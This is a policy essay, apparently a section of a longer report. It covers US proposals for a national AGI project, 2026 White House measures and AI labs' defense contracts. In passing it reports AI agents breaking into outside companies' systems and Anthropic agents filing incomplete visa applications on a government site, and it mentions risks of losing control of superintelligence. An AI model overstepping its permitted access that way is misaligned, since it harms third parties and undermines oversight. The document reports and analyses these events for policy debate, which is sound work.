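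*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is based on this reaction. It proposes that rivals would answer any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage, and calls this "mutually assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr discuss the paper in their 2025 RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*.) If rivals did this, the entente might never reach military superiority. But a rival would have to notice the bid in time, be able to stop it, and accept the risk of starting a war.

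Amodei's offer to share the benefits gives adversaries a reason to wait, if they believe it. But nothing would force the coalition to keep sharing once it had military superiority. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Some of what he wrote in January 2026 makes the offer less believable. He wanted democracies to be able to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", and he raised the possibility that people could no longer accept autocracy once powerful AI exists. Ordinary Chinese citizens might do very well out of the bargain, but their leaders would decide whether to accept it, and leaders who read these passages could conclude that they would eventually lose power if they joined the coalition.

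The early signs from China were not encouraging. Alberto reported that the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, attacked the September proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI and exclude the country from global governance. The article doesn't show what Chinese officials would accept in private. RAND's *Reducing AI Risks* (2025) suggested that AGI could raise the risk of conflict between the two countries but also give them new reasons to cooperate.

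Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But in *The Race to What?* (2026), he asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination, when manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. If it wouldn't, China has less reason to strike first, but the coalition also has less to bargain with, since China's fear and the coalition's leverage both depend on how decisive AI is expected to be.

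*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), a later RAND proposal, does not rely on that forecast. It recommends that the United States make its AI infrastructure more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, so that the country can avoid disaster however the technology develops. It does not recommend trying to win the race to AGI or to slow it. This strategy would not require China to wait or to accept American terms, but it also offers no equivalent of Amodei's "eternal 1991".

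## What is the case for a government-run AGI project?

Amodei's coalition would let private companies build AI, but Aschenbrenner thinks the job is too dangerous for them. In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, he predicts that AGI will arrive around 2027 and speed up AI research so much that superintelligence follows by about 2030. One of the essays, *The Free World Must Prevail*, argues that democracies must reach superintelligence first. Another, *The Project*, gives five reasons why the US government must take charge of the effort.

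### Five reasons for a state project

The first argument for a government-run project is the military value of superintelligence. Aschenbrenner's example is the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost tens of thousands of people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that pace, a lead of two or three years in AI would become a lead of 20 or 30 years in weapons.

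This assumes that factories, test ranges and armies can keep up with the research. Aschenbrenner expects robots to do much of the building, but he admits nobody knows how much friction there will be. A technology's military value also doesn't by itself show that the government should direct its development, since the United States buys its bombers from private firms.

Aschenbrenner also argues that neither a chief executive nor a nonprofit board should command the most powerful weapon in the world. Private companies make parts for nuclear weapons, but the government never lets them possess a finished one. He writes that courts, elections and officers' refusal to follow illegal orders have restrained the American government for centuries, whereas the special governance arrangements at AI labs "collapsed the first time they were tested." He presumably means OpenAI, whose board dismissed Altman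 in November 2023 and took him back within days.

Aschenbrenner's own forecast weakens this argument. Officers can stop an illegal order by refusing it only while the government needs them to carry it out. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he warns that a dictator could have a robotic army and police force programmed for perfect obedience. An American president with the same army wouldn't need officers who might refuse. A constitutional government may still be a better owner than a company, but today's constitutional checks might not be enough. Aschenbrenner partly accepts this, noting that even the vice president didn't know about the Manhattan Project and suggesting that the Senate should confirm the new project's key officials.

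He thinks the threat of espionage might justify the project on its own. If Chinese spies can copy a lab's model weights, American research benefits China too, and the thieves can ignore the lab's safety precautions. He doubts that a private company could withstand the full effort of a foreign intelligence service. The government could vet researchers, monitor them constantly, make them work in secure rooms, and defend the data centers against physical attack. But it could do most of this for a private lab as well, just as it already protects secrets at defense contractors without running them.

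Aschenbrenner's fourth reason is that someone will have to make hard decisions about safety during a single frantic year. He imagines officials whose tests of a new system give ambiguous results. They could delay the next training run by three months to learn more, but they have intelligence that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow for this and competing companies would press on, while a single project could use some of its lead to work on safety.

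He admits he isn't confident that a government would handle such decisions competently, only that startups would do worse. But the pressure to continue in his example comes from China, not shareholders, and a government would feel it at least as strongly as a company would.

Finally, he argues that someone will have to stabilize the world by stopping hostile states and terrorists from using superintelligence to build new weapons, and by negotiating and, if necessary, enforcing a nonproliferation agreement. No company could legitimately do this. But a government can make treaties about a technology without building it, so this reason, like the one about espionage, supports a large role for the state more clearly than it supports a state project. Of his arguments, the one about command most requires officials to have the final say over the system itself.

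### A contractor, a merger or a ministry

Aschenbrenner thinks the government might deal with the labs as the Defense Department deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or might form a joint venture with the labs and the big cloud companies. He doesn't expect the military to employ the labs' staff directly, although he doesn't rule it out. He expects the leading labs to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He expects all this to be under way at some point between late 2026 and 2028.

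Companies would keep the civilian business. Boeing built the B-29, B-47 and B-52 bombers with the military, then used the technology in the 707 airliner. Today it can sell airliners freely but stealth fighters only to the government. Aschenbrenner expects a similar division for superintelligence once the most dangerous years have passed. This division may be harder to arrange than he suggests, because a bomber and an airliner are different machines, while a single general AI model could do both military and civilian work.

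The contractor model also fits awkwardly with his argument about command. He concedes in a footnote that his project would be "unprecedentedly privatized" for a weapon of mass destruction. When private employees build and maintain the system, officials have final authority over it only if those employees can't use it without permission.

*The AI guys meet national security*, a critique from June 2024, objects that Aschenbrenner ignores the constraints of American politics. Expanding the country's electricity supply by tens of percent within a few years would require permits and environmental approval, and voters might object to his plan to burn natural gas. Aschenbrenner responds by citing the pandemic. Almost nobody in power took the virus seriously in early 2020, yet within weeks Congress had approved trillions of dollars in spending. This shows that Congress can spend quickly in an emergency,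 but it is weaker evidence that the country can build power plants quickly, which is the critic's main concern.

Aschenbrenner wants two groups of foreign partners. The closer group would be modelled on the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt secretly agreed to pool their work on the atomic bomb and not to use it against each other, or against anyone else without mutual consent. It would include Britain, where Google DeepMind is based, along with other NATO members, Japan and South Korea. The wider group, which could include non-democracies, would be modelled on Atoms for Peace and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. As in Amodei's plan, its members would share the benefits. Aschenbrenner adds a promise that the coalition wouldn't use superintelligence to attack them. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept limits on how they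 used AI.

The Quebec model is more specific about power than Amodei's plan, since it would give each close ally a veto over the use of the weapon. But Congress weakened the original agreement in 1946 by restricting the sharing of nuclear information, even with Britain, which went on to build its own bomb.

### From "it will happen" to "you should join"

*The Project* is mostly about what governments will do, but near the end Aschenbrenner writes that the researchers who "get the call" will have a duty: it will be "our duty to serve the free world—and all of humanity." *The Free World Must Prevail* goes further, saying that American AI labs have a duty to work with the military and the intelligence community, and that "we owe our peace and freedom" to American economic and military preeminence. This is close to Karp's version of the service argument. It includes duties to lead and to supply.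 The argument about command adds a duty to defer, because Aschenbrenner thinks the country will need the government in charge whichever administration is in office.

Yet he says his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive". On this reading, he is only predicting that the state will take over.

A prediction can't create a duty by itself. Someone who correctly foresaw a European war in 1910 did not therefore owe anybody military service. Aschenbrenner also needs to show that the project would protect people better than the alternatives, and that researchers would improve it by joining. His five reasons are meant to show the first, so the normative argument matters more than he suggests.

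The claim that the project is inevitable may even give researchers a reason to stay away. If the project will succeed whoever joins, one more researcher makes little difference. If qualified researchers are so scarce that each one matters, enough of them could delay or stop the project by refusing to join, so it isn't inevitable.

Aschenbrenner thinks the government will inevitably start an AGI project, but it might do so early or late, with or without allies, and under competent or incompetent officials. A researcher who could make the project safer would therefore have a reason to join even if she wished it didn't exist.

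But that reason depends on the terms. She would want to know who would command the finished system and whether her managers would listen to a warning. She would also want to know whether she could quit, because Aschenbrenner expects the security rules to include "reduced freedom to leave". The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would build the bomb first, and he left in 1944 after learning that it wouldn't. If a rival's progress creates the duty, the duty should end when the rival drops out.

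### The Commission's recommendation

Five months after Aschenbrenner's essays appeared, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a similar proposal. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress created the Commission in 2000 to advise it on the security implications of trade with China. All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report, and they named this recommendation among the ten most important of its 32.

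The Commission's proposal resembles a procurement program more than a secret laboratory. Congress would give the executive branch money and broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. The secretary of defense would assign a "DX" rating to goods the AI industry needs. That rating is the highest priority in a system that makes suppliers fill defense orders ahead of others. The Commission defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive domain and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", though the quoted phrase describes something closer to superintelligence.

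The recommendation doesn't mention lab security, safety testing or who would control the result. It takes up only one of Aschenbrenner's five reasons, the need to beat China to a powerful technology. A lab could follow its terms by accepting federal money and building faster without improving its poor security. Other laws were unlikely to address these omissions because, as Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) noted, neither Congress nor the Trump administration intended to regulate the industry much.

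The Commission had heard 59 expert witnesses at six public hearings that year, one of them on emerging technologies. The report's introduction describes China's subsidies for high-tech industries, including AI, and its strategy of using technology to modernize the military and suppress dissent. According to The Decoder, the report calls the United States and China "neck and neck" in critical technologies, with the leader varying by technology. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised Karp at Palantir, told Reuters that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power.

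These points support the view that China is a serious competitor, but they don't show that it was trying to build AGI or that a crash program would be the best response if it were.

### What Gladstone AI found

Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that studies the national security risks of AI, investigated how a national project could succeed or fail. For *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), they spent 12 months interviewing more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals and constitutional lawyers. They and former special forces operators also inspected a data center in November 2024.

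One of the operators judged that an attack costing about $20,000 could destroy a key component of the site. The center's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months and perhaps a year, leaving a $2 billion facility idle. The same operator said that cheap additions to the building would block the cheapest versions of the attack. Harris and Harris also found that American data centers rely on Chinese parts, some of which have no other supplier, and concluded that China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab.

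They therefore want the country to secure its labs before trying to speed them up. Until it does, they argue, faster American progress will help China at least as much as it helps the United States. The Commission's recommendation does not mention this step.

Harris and Harris are also more worried than the Commission about the technology itself. They asked 12 current and former researchers at frontier labs how likely people were to lose control of superintelligence, and most of the estimates fell between 10 and 80 percent. They want separate leaders for strategy, security and control to approve any risky training run, and the project to be able to halt. They hope that better intelligence on China would give the United States the option of not building superintelligence if it seemed unlikely that anyone could control it.

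Their section on command goes further than Aschenbrenner's. They think the checks and balances of American democracy "simply fall apart in the face of superintelligence", and that a political appointee could end up with more power than any leader in history. They would borrow from the rules for nuclear weapons, for example by requiring several people to approve major decisions, and they want these safeguards in place before anyone needs them.

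Harris and Harris think the Department of Energy would be the most suitable owner, but most of the energy, defense and security specialists they interviewed, some of them officials, doubted that the government could run the project well from day to day. Harris and Harris would limit the state to high-level supervision and close monitoring of security, control and the chain of command. Investors would continue to pay for more capable models. The largest cloud companies were already expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to almost a fifth of the federal government's discretionary budget. Public money would pay for security, control research and oversight, which investors have little reason to fund.

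Readers can't check much of this, because most of the sources are anonymous and Harris and Harris blacked out many details. The claim that China has penetrated every lab needs the most caution. They support it with insiders' accounts and known cases of spying on particular companies, but these don't prove that every lab has been penetrated. The finding about data centers is stronger because people with relevant experience inspected a real site, though the cost estimate comes from one visit.

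### Does the forecast help to create the race?

Officials can read forecasts of their own behavior, so a widely read prediction of an AGI race may make such a race more likely. International relations scholars explain how with the theory of securitization, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that people accept measures they would normally reject. Governments can do this on behalf of the nation or of humanity, and the choice affects what they do next.

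The political scientist Nathan Sears studied attempts to treat dangers such as nuclear weapons and climate change as threats to all of humanity. He called the usual result "macrosecuritisation failure". *Two meetings*, a tribute in the journal *Global Policy*, describes his theory as an explanation of why great powers fail to address existential risks. Sears argued that these attempts tend to fail when governments see the danger mainly as a matter of national survival. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, but the United States and the Soviet Union didn't trust each other enough to go without the bomb.

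On this theory, Aschenbrenner's essays help create the race they describe. If American officials come to believe that the country's survival depends on reaching AGI first, they will see a pause as surrender. Chinese officials who see the American project will have more reason to start their own. Critics at home may also find it harder to be heard. *The AI guys meet national security* complains that anyone who questions the need for the project can expect to be treated as a traitor. It also calls Aschenbrenner's strong fear of China odd, given that he thinks people may struggle to control superintelligence at all.

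Some evidence suggests that the essays had an effect. Harris and Harris credit them with bringing the idea of a Manhattan Project for AI into the mainstream. In *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter blamed the Commission's recommendation partly on the number of important people who had read Aschenbrenner. That doesn't show he changed any commissioner's mind. The idea was also older than his essays, since a lab researcher had urged Harris and Harris to recommend nationalization almost a year earlier.

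Aschenbrenner can reply that governments will notice a decisive weapon whether or not anybody writes about it, and that if everyone keeps quiet, officials will get involved later, in a panic and after spies have taken the most important secrets. Harris and Harris make a similar argument. They accept that a national project would invite China to accelerate its own work and sabotage the American effort, but say that this is "arguably the trajectory we're on anyway". They cite a Chinese plan, announced in January 2025, to invest a trillion yuan in AI infrastructure. The plan is some evidence of ambition, but governments also want data centers for ordinary economic reasons.

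The reply gives good reason to expect governments to treat advanced AI as a security matter, but it doesn't settle whether they will mainly fear each other or the technology. Sears found some partial successes, including the agreements on biological weapons and the ozone layer.

Aschenbrenner doubts that an arms control agreement on AI could work. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union could safely cut their arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of warheads, so a side that cheated would gain little. If both had cut to zero, the first to cheat would have gained an enormous advantage. He thinks an AI treaty would resemble disarmament to zero, because a few months' head start could be decisive.

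This is a serious argument against relying on promises, but a weaker one against a treaty with good inspections, which could catch a cheater before the head start became decisive. Harris and Harris still want the United States to develop chips that would let each side check the other's compliance, though they say that none of the security professionals they spoke to takes cooperation with China seriously today. The fear that makes a treaty unstable also depends partly on how valuable the two governments believe a few months' lead would be, and Aschenbrenner's essays are an attempt to persuade one of them.

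The history of nuclear weapons suggests that these beliefs matter most before a state comes to depend on the technology. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) uses that history to explain how states adopt a technology that endangers everyone and then can't give it up. In a summary of the paper, its author notes that people disagreed at first about whether the bomb was an existential threat, and suggests that AI may follow the same pattern.

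Treating AI as a threat to all of humanity would also carry risks. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) ask whether Sears's approach would safeguard humanity or globalize power. A body strong enough to stop every AGI project in the world would need somebody to restrain it.

The securitization objection is stronger against some proposals than others. Better protection for model weights and data centers would be useful whether officials feared China, the technology or both. The Commission's program would be much less useful to a government that came to fear the technology more than China, because the program's stated purpose is to race to AGI.

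## How far has the United States moved towards a national AGI project?

By early December 2026, Congress had not funded the race to AGI that the Commission recommended, and there was no public sign of a government project to build AGI. The Trump administration had taken four smaller steps. It published an AI Action Plan in July 2025 and started a science program called the Genesis Mission that November. In September 2026 it reached a voluntary safety agreement with six companies, the White House Accord, and in October it set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. These and related steps compare as follows with the features of the project that Aschenbrenner describes.

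| Mark of a national project | Closest step by early December 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Public money on the scale of the build-out | About $30 billion in federal equity deals across several industries | Four companies planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026 alone |
| Merged labs | An agreement to meet and set common safety standards | The labs remain separate and compete |
| A government chain of command | A task force that reports to the president | Companies still decide what to train and release |
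| Secured sites | National laboratories in the Genesis Mission, and federal land for private data centers | Labs still train their best models in commercial data centers |
| Cleared staff | Vetting for people who use the Genesis Mission's computing platform | Frontier researchers need no clearance for their ordinary work |

### The Action Plan and the Genesis Mission

*Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* applies mainly to the government itself, according to its entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). Under the plan, agencies are to speed up permits for data centers, remove rules that slow AI down and promote American AI abroad, while private companies do the building. This gave Lehane some of what he had asked for on OpenAI's behalf four months earlier.

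The plan makes two recommendations that would matter to a national project. It calls for high-security data centers for military and intelligence work, and it recommends that the Defense Department sign agreements with cloud companies giving it priority access to computing power in a national emergency. Under such agreements, the government would still be a customer of those companies.

The Genesis Mission aims to speed up scientific discovery with AI, though its language is much closer to what the Commission wanted. Trump's executive order of November 24, 2025 calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project." It directs the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers with the government's scientific data, so that researchers can train scientific models and build AI agents that test hypotheses and run experiments. The order lists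 fields such as biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors, but it never mentions AGI, and the mission could succeed whoever builds the most general models.

In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. In the terms of the service argument, these labs accepted a duty to supply government scientists, but they didn't hand over their research programs or agree to stop competing.

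Still, the mission could make a later AGI project easier to start. Harris and Harris considered the Department of Energy the most suitable owner for such a project, and its laboratories already have guarded sites, employees with security clearances and experience with nuclear secrets. AI labs that work with the department now will learn its security rules, and its officials will learn how the models behave. But this knowledge would be just as useful if the government only ever wanted to buy AI.

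### Public and private money

An executive order can't appropriate money, and the Genesis order made its implementation depend on funds from Congress. The department announced initial investments of a little over $320 million in December 2025. By contrast, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to figures that the Financial Times compiled and Tom's Hardware reported. The department's initial sum is about 0.04% of that. The comparison slightly overstates the companies' spending on frontier models, because some of the money goes towards serving ordinary cloud customers.

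The federal government has spent more on buying shares. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counted 43 deals for stock, or for rights to acquire it, since Trump's second term began. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that they cost around $30 billion. The money went to chip companies as well as mining, energy and quantum computing companies. The largest chip deal was an $8.9 billion investment in Intel in August 2025, which gave the government 9.9 percent of the company.

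Public funding is weaker evidence of a national project than the other marks, because the government could take charge of AGI without paying for most of it. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner points out that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program each cost about 0.4 percent of national income in their peak years, which would be roughly $100 billion a year today. Four companies now plan to spend about seven times as much. He expected Congress to provide trillions because he doubted that anyone else could, but investors have turned out to be willing. Harris and Harris proposed that private money pay for capability and public money for security and oversight.

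The scale of the spending also makes a secret project unlikely. The Manhattan Project hid whole towns, but a modern equivalent would need enormous numbers of chips from a few suppliers and as much electricity as a city. Several hundred well-known researchers would also have to leave their current jobs, and their absence would be hard to hide.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed a one-page agreement with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Karp and Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign. The Accord asks each company to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and to make sure they don't hack into other systems. An internal team and then an outside auditor check that these controls work, and an independent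 committee of the company's board oversees both.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution." Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), though its text allows for lawmakers to adopt the measures later. It also does not establish a government auditor or a standard way of testing models (Business Standard, *US AI accord*).

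The Accord is almost the opposite of a chain of command, because a company director heads each company's oversight system. It could still do some good. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026) that self-regulation can be effective, but that safety and public trust will also require government involvement.

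There has been some follow-through. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reported that the companies met administration officials in early December and promised to have internal teams and outside auditors in place by the end of the year. The independent oversight committee was to meet by January 31, 2027, but nobody can fine a company for missing either deadline.

On the day of the signing, Trump also ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. This makes official documents easy to misread. A federal "super intelligence program" might now develop software for processing tax returns, so readers can't tell from the name whether the government is trying to build AI far more capable than people.

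### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4 and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Trump said it would "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and protect Americans' interests. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high," according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

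The Force's other leaders and its tasks suggest something more modest than Aschenbrenner's project, even though its head is an intelligence chief who wants to be first and answers directly to the president. Clayton's three deputies are the Pentagon's chief technology officer, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection, and the head of the government's personnel office. Under the charter, as described in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, they are to examine the risks of AI to sectors such as finance, energy and water. They have 120 days to write a report for Trump on those risks, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. They are also to consider whether the law should require labs to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards.

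The Force adopted its charter at its first meeting, on October 15 (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It set up three committees, on incident reporting and response, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that Clayton and the national cyber director would lead a separate group on carrying out the Accord. The Force also commissioned the president's science advisers to study the risks of AI. The advisers had published no findings by early December, and their report is due in early February 2027. The White House, quoted in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, said the Force's members did not discuss any new laws or rules.

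Clayton has since described a somewhat tougher role. "The American people want to know the government is the cop on the beat," he said on October 17, in an interview quoted in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He gave the example of tests in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. He said officials immediately told the company to help those affected and prevent it from happening again. He also said the Force was considering mandatory incident reports.

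Mandatory reporting would legally require labs to defer on at least one matter, but policing labs is different from running them. Harris and Harris wanted officials who could approve each risky training run and halt the whole project, and the reported charter includes neither power. The Pentagon's threat earlier in the year to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic was a more direct attempt to command a lab.

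On November 5, the Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force, which coordinates investigations and prosecutions involving AI and acts as the department's contact with Clayton's group. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says the task force's impact remains to be seen. Under its founding memorandum, the task force also advises on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation," so even the administration's prosecutors have instructions to help the industry grow.

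A task force also depends on the president who created it. Democratic Representative Lori Trahan complained that the Force lacked a lasting strategy with authority from Congress. Any AGI project would need such a strategy, since it would have to sign multi-year contracts and survive a change of president.

### Shares, bans and nationalization

Public ownership of AI companies gained support in 2026, though the leading proposal would give the government little control. In June, Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders both expressed interest in public stakes in AI companies (PYMNTS, *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes*, 2026). In July, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 percent of the company. Altman also suggested that other leading labs contribute similar stakes to a government-run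 fund, so that the public could share in their growth.

CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Trump, asked later about such stakes, told TIME "I might." At the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking, a 5 percent stake would be worth $70 billion, more than twice what the government had spent on all 43 of its equity deals. But the Intel deal, which Trump treats as a model, did not include a board seat. A similar stake in OpenAI would make the government richer if the company grew quickly but would give it no say over safety. It might also make officials less willing to slow the company down.

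Trump has influenced AI companies without owning them. Nvidia's board dismissed its chief executive, Jensen Huang, in November and took him back less than two weeks later, allegedly after intense lobbying by the White House. Trump then said it was "probably not too late" for the government to own part of Nvidia too, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026). If the lobbying account is right, a president can have considerable power over an AI company without a formal chain of command or the rules that would come with one.

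Outright nationalization remains a proposal from commentators. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs can't be trusted with. This is close to Aschenbrenner's argument about command, though Ackerman writes from the left and worries about jobs and freedom as well as survival. Adam Thierer disagrees in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), arguing that every major technological revolution brings calls for central control or public ownership, always for the same reasons. That history is a good reason to be suspicious of such calls, but AI companies, unlike most earlier industries, have warned that their own products might end civilization.

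The bill in Congress that would give the government the most authority over AGI is intended to prevent AGI. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026), it would permanently ban superintelligence, temporarily halt some advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Companies would need the department's permission to develop or release advanced models, and it could order them to disconnect or disable dangerous ones. The bill was still in committee in the autumn, and Sanders plans to revive it in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

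Anthropic has drafted a much narrower bill. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to at least 50 people. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* reports that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control, and that only the Commerce Department could bring the case to court. Both bills would give elected government authority over the labs on some decisions, but neither would have the government build AI itself.

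Democrats will control Congress from January. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that some skeptical Republicans might help them regulate AI. Trump, who can veto what they pass, still opposes anything that might hold the industry back.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

In 2024, Aschenbrenner predicted that the mood in Washington would turn somber around 2026 or 2027, and that some form of government AGI project would follow by 2027 or 2028.

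He was partly right about the mood. By the autumn of 2026, AI had become a volatile issue in the midterm elections, and members of both parties were calling for action after AI agents broke into outside companies' systems. But the president was not somber, and called the idea that AI will take over the world a "Hoax."

Aschenbrenner was less accurate about what alarmed officials would want. He expected fear of the technology and fear of China to lead them to support a project that would be both safer and faster. In 2026 the people who feared the technology were mostly not the people who feared China. Those most afraid of the technology, such as Sanders, wanted to restrict or ban it, while those most concerned about China, including Trump, wanted the companies to keep going with little interference, even as his administration opened a dialogue with Beijing. A project needs a coalition of both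 groups, which hasn't formed.

Frontier models now solve complicated problems on their own and write code for the companies that develop them, much as Aschenbrenner expected, so slow technical progress doesn't explain why the United States hasn't moved further towards a national project. Companies have funded their work without Congress, which removed one of their strongest practical reasons to accept a government partner.

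His deadline hasn't passed, and he always expected officials to move suddenly, as they did in the pandemic. A disastrous attack by rogue agents, or proof that China had stolen a leading model, could bring the two groups together within weeks. Without such a shock, a project by the end of 2027 looks unlikely. Officials would still have to merge competing companies, move their researchers to a secure site and decide who commands the result, and by December 2026 they had not publicly begun any of this.

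## What work did the labs take on for defense and intelligence agencies?

US defense and intelligence agencies have become customers of the frontier labs, though the government has not taken charge of the labs. At the start of 2024, OpenAI still banned military use of its models. By the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each had a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, and Meta had opened Llama to the armed forces. Most of the work the companies described was analysis, planning and paperwork, but some was closer to combat. Their stated reasons for taking on the work ranged from defending democracy to cutting red tape.

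### OpenAI: from a ban to a Pentagon contract

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's policy prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) reported that the company then rewrote the policy. The new version kept a rule against harming people, with weapons as an example, but removed the reference to the military. Spokesperson Niko Felix said OpenAI wanted principles that were easy to remember. He declined to say whether the rule against harm still covered all military use.

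OpenAI also gave a practical reason for changing its policy. It was already working with DARPA on tools to secure open-source software, and a spokesperson quoted by Verdict said it was unclear whether the old policy allowed such work. This explains why OpenAI wanted its policy to allow some defense work, but it doesn't show that the company had a duty to do that work. OpenAI could have made an exception for cyber defense and kept the rest of the ban.

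Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written with OpenAI researchers in 2022 about the risks of military use, told The Intercept that OpenAI's new policy seemed to emphasize legality over safety. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, thought it left room for OpenAI to support military operations as long as it avoided weapons "narrowly defined". She considered it disingenuous to treat a weapon as separate from the command systems around it.

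OpenAI's partnership with the weapons maker Anduril, announced in December 2024, soon tested her objection. The companies planned to improve Anduril's defenses against drones, partly by training OpenAI's models on Anduril's data about drone threats, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024). Quartz reported that the models would quickly combine urgent information and reduce the burden on human operators. The companies gave reasons close to the duties to lead and to supply. Their press release, published by ASDNews as *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), emphasized protecting American and allied troops.

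OpenAI still banned the use of its models for weapons or for destroying property. But a drone is property, and a system that shoots one down is a weapon in the ordinary sense. OpenAI could reply that its models would only help operators understand a threat, a distinction Suchman objected to. A better reply is that stopping an attack is different from launching one, but that replaces a ban on weapons with a judgment about which weapons are defensive.

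In June 2025, the Pentagon awarded OpenAI an agreement worth up to $200 million. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) describes the work as prototypes for "warfighting and enterprise domains". In public, OpenAI (2025) focused on the milder uses, giving as examples health care for service members and their families, data on military programs and purchases, and cyber defense. A Pentagon official said the prototypes would include AI agents that complete mundane tasks, according to Breaking Defense's *'OpenAI For Government' launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025), and OpenAI repeated that customers could not use its models for weapons.

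OpenAI's announcement gave better public service as the reason for the work, which was meant to help government employees spend less time on paperwork. That is a public benefit, but a company could provide it without owing the state anything. Altman had come closer to describing a duty that April, when he said of national security work that "we have to and are proud to" do it, as quoted in Newsio's *OpenAI wins $200 million U.S. defense contract* (2025).

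### Anthropic's classified work

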